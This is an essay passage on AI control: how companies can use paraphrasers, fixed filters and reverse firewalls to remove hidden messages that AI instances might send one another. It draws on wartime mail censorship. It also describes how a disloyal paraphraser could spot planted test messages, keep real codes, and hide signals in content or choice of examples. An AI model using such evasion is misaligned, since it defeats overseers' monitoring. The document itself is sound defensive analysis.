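Like the Korean censors, a model from another developer can read the text without having the sender's background. Its word probabilities differ from the sender's, so it can't recover a message that depends on the sender's exact probabilities. Judging by the coordination experiments of Aharon and colleagues, it is also less likely to find the same options obvious.

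A censor from a different developer is not necessarily independent, because companies train on much of the same public text, and some train on text that other companies' models wrote. A company that sends its messages to another developer's servers also has to trust that developer not to leak them. It can avoid this risk by running an open model on its own machines.

A fixed program, such as Metere's filter, has no aims and can't be persuaded. It always applies the same rules, which the company can read. But it changes only what its author thought to list, and a sender who knows the list can hide a message in something that isn't on it. It also can't tell a real acronym from an invented one without a list of real ones. The company still has to trust the author and whoever installs the updates, but it can check a few thousand lines of code more thoroughly than billions of weights.

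### Two censors in series

Suppose two censors each fail to remove 5 percent of hidden messages, and a message reaches the receiver only if both fail. If their failures are independent, this happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, or 0.25 percent. If they have exactly the same blind spot, it happens 5 percent of the time and the second censor adds nothing. For a failure rate p and a correlation ρ between the failures, the probability that both fail is

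p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Second censor misses what the first missed | Coded messages that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% | 26 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 50 |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.2, almost five times as many messages get through as with independent censors. Two copies of one paraphraser with the same instructions probably belong near the bottom of the table. A language model followed by a fixed program should do better because the two work differently, but a code in the choice of examples might get past both.

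A second censor increases the risk of a leak, because one disloyal censor is enough. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking a message, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The first censor also can't remove a code that the second one adds, because it sees the text earlier. This is a good reason to put a fixed program last. The program can overwrite any code that the paraphraser has put in the layout, the invisible characters or the synonyms on the program's list, but not one in the content.

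A second rewrite can also add errors. The mild paraphraser in the loan experiment damaged 3 percent of the summaries, and running it twice would damage about 6 percent if its errors were independent.

### When the censors disagree

From 1942, internees' mail in American internment camps could be censored twice. Camp censors read it first, and international letters then went to a special unit of the Office of Censorship. The Office and the Immigration and Naturalization Service had different rules, and Fiset describes how the special unit returned letters weeks or even months after the camp had passed them. It could return a letter for a twenty-fifth line of writing or a remark about the cold weather.

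In one case, the commander at Fort Missoula in Montana limited detainees to one letter in Italian a week to relieve his overworked censor. An Italian seaman mentioned this limit to his correspondent. The special unit sent the letter back with a note that the seaman was wrong, because the regulations allowed two.

Disagreements like this don't measure how well either office could find a code. Similarly, a company can't tell how well two paraphrasers remove hidden messages from how often their outputs differ, because two paraphrases can differ in almost every word and still preserve the same hidden bit in the content.

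In August 1943 the special unit began a two-month trial on the domestic mail of one German crew, which the Service had until then kept for its own censors. The trial produced only two intelligence reports, whereas the unit had earlier written about one for every 64 letters it read. Letters took an average of thirteen days, almost twice as long as promised. The crew complained to the Swiss, who represented Germany's interests, and the trial ended. The low yield may mean the letters were harmless, but it would also have been low if the examiners had missed what was there.

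Byron Price, the director of the Office, wanted a single unit to read all of an internee's mail. He argued that if one letter bypassed the unit, the examiners might not understand a later letter that referred to it. The same argument counts against dividing an AI instance's messages among several paraphrasers. Dividing them would show a disloyal paraphraser less of a long hidden message, but it would also make the message harder for an honest paraphraser to notice.

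Under the 1965 manual, stations accepted an earlier check by another American or allied censorship unless they had a strong reason to repeat it. This let them read more of the remaining mail, but it also made an honest censor less likely to read a letter that a disloyal one had already passed.

### Planting messages and checking originals

A company can measure a paraphraser's failure rate by planting messages with a known code and trying to decode them after paraphrasing. Even if none gets through, the true rate may be above zero. A paraphraser that misses 5 percent of such messages would stop 59 in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. If it stops all 59, the company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.25 percent with the same confidence would require stopping about 1,200 messages without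 a miss.

The same tests can reveal shared faults. The company sends each planted message through each paraphraser separately and counts the messages that both miss. If each misses 5 percent, the company should expect both to miss about 3 of 1,200 messages when their failures are independent, and about 32 when the correlation between their failures is 0.5.

These figures apply only to the kind of code the company planted. A disloyal paraphraser might also recognize a test and behave well. The company can make tests harder to recognize by having a copy of the sender write the planted messages and mixing them with ordinary traffic. But if the real sender marks its messages with a signal the company doesn't know about, the paraphraser can use that signal to preserve the genuine codes while destroying all the planted ones.

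The company can limit a paraphraser's chances to insert its own coded messages by supplying the random numbers it uses to choose words. If the company records those numbers along with the original text, it can run the same model again on a separate machine and compare the results. On hardware that gives repeatable results, any difference means something has interfered with the text or the software. Matching results don't show that the model is trustworthy, because a tendency built into its weights to insert such messages would appear in both runs.

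The company can also use the originals for random checks. Suppose a disloyal paraphraser handles a thousand messages a day and preserves a code in one of them, and the company examines ten at random each day. The company has a 1 percent chance of drawing the coded message on any given day and a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one within a hundred days. It would still have to recognize the code, but it can recheck the archive when it has a better decoder, which the wartime offices could not do with letters they had delivered.

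### Reverse firewalls

In 2015 the cryptographers Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the cryptographic reverse firewall, a censor that needs no access to the secrets it protects. It protects the owner of a computer that may be leaking secrets, for instance because somebody has tampered with its encryption software. The firewall changes each outgoing message to remove the leak while still letting the legitimate message through.

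This works with ciphers that have many encrypted forms for each message, such as ElGamal. Here is an example with very small numbers, in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. The receiver chooses a secret number, 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. To send the message 6, the sender picks a random number r, say 4, and transmits a pair of numbers:

2⁴ = 16 and 6 × 8⁴ = 12

The receiver raises the first number to the power of her secret, which gives 16³ = 2, and divides the second number by the result. This gives 12 ÷ 2 = 6, which is the message.

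There are eleven useful values of r, and each gives a different pair for the same message. Tampered software could choose r deliberately and leak up to 3.5 bits, just as Simmons's sender leaked one bit by choosing between two encrypted forms. The reverse firewall therefore picks its own random number, say 5, and multiplies the pair by 2⁵ = 9 and 8⁵ = 16:

16 × 9 = 6 and 12 × 16 = 8

The receiver now calculates 6³ = 9 and divides 8 by 9. The answer is again 6, because 9 × 6 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. All eleven pairs are now equally likely whatever r the software chose, so its choice conveys nothing.

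The firewall needed only the published number 8. With the very large numbers that real systems use, it could not work out the message. A corrupt firewall could fail to change the pair, or use its own random number to send a signal, but it could not reveal the message. The owner can also put several firewalls in series. One honest firewall is enough to remove the leak, and none of them can read the message.

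The protection covers only the choice between encrypted forms. The software can still leak a bit by sending nothing or by sending a pair that doesn't decrypt properly. More importantly for AI instances, the sender also chooses the message. If it hides a code in the wording before encrypting the text, the code will still be there when the receiver decrypts it.

The firewall could do the same for prose only if it could pick at random from all the texts with the same meaning. Arithmetic makes this possible for the encrypted pairs, but nobody can list every acceptable way to write a page of advice, and people may disagree about whether two versions mean the same thing. A paraphraser also has to read the page to reword it, so the company has to trust it with the contents.

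Small parts of a text do have the necessary structure. In the letter with forty pairs of synonyms, a simple program can toss a coin for each pair and remove all 40 bits without any analysis of meaning. It can shuffle the fields of a record in the same way. If the coin tosses come from a public source that neither the sender nor the program's author controls, the program makes no choices that could hide a message. However, someone must first list which versions are interchangeable, and no such list exists for the examples, the emphasis and the selection of facts.
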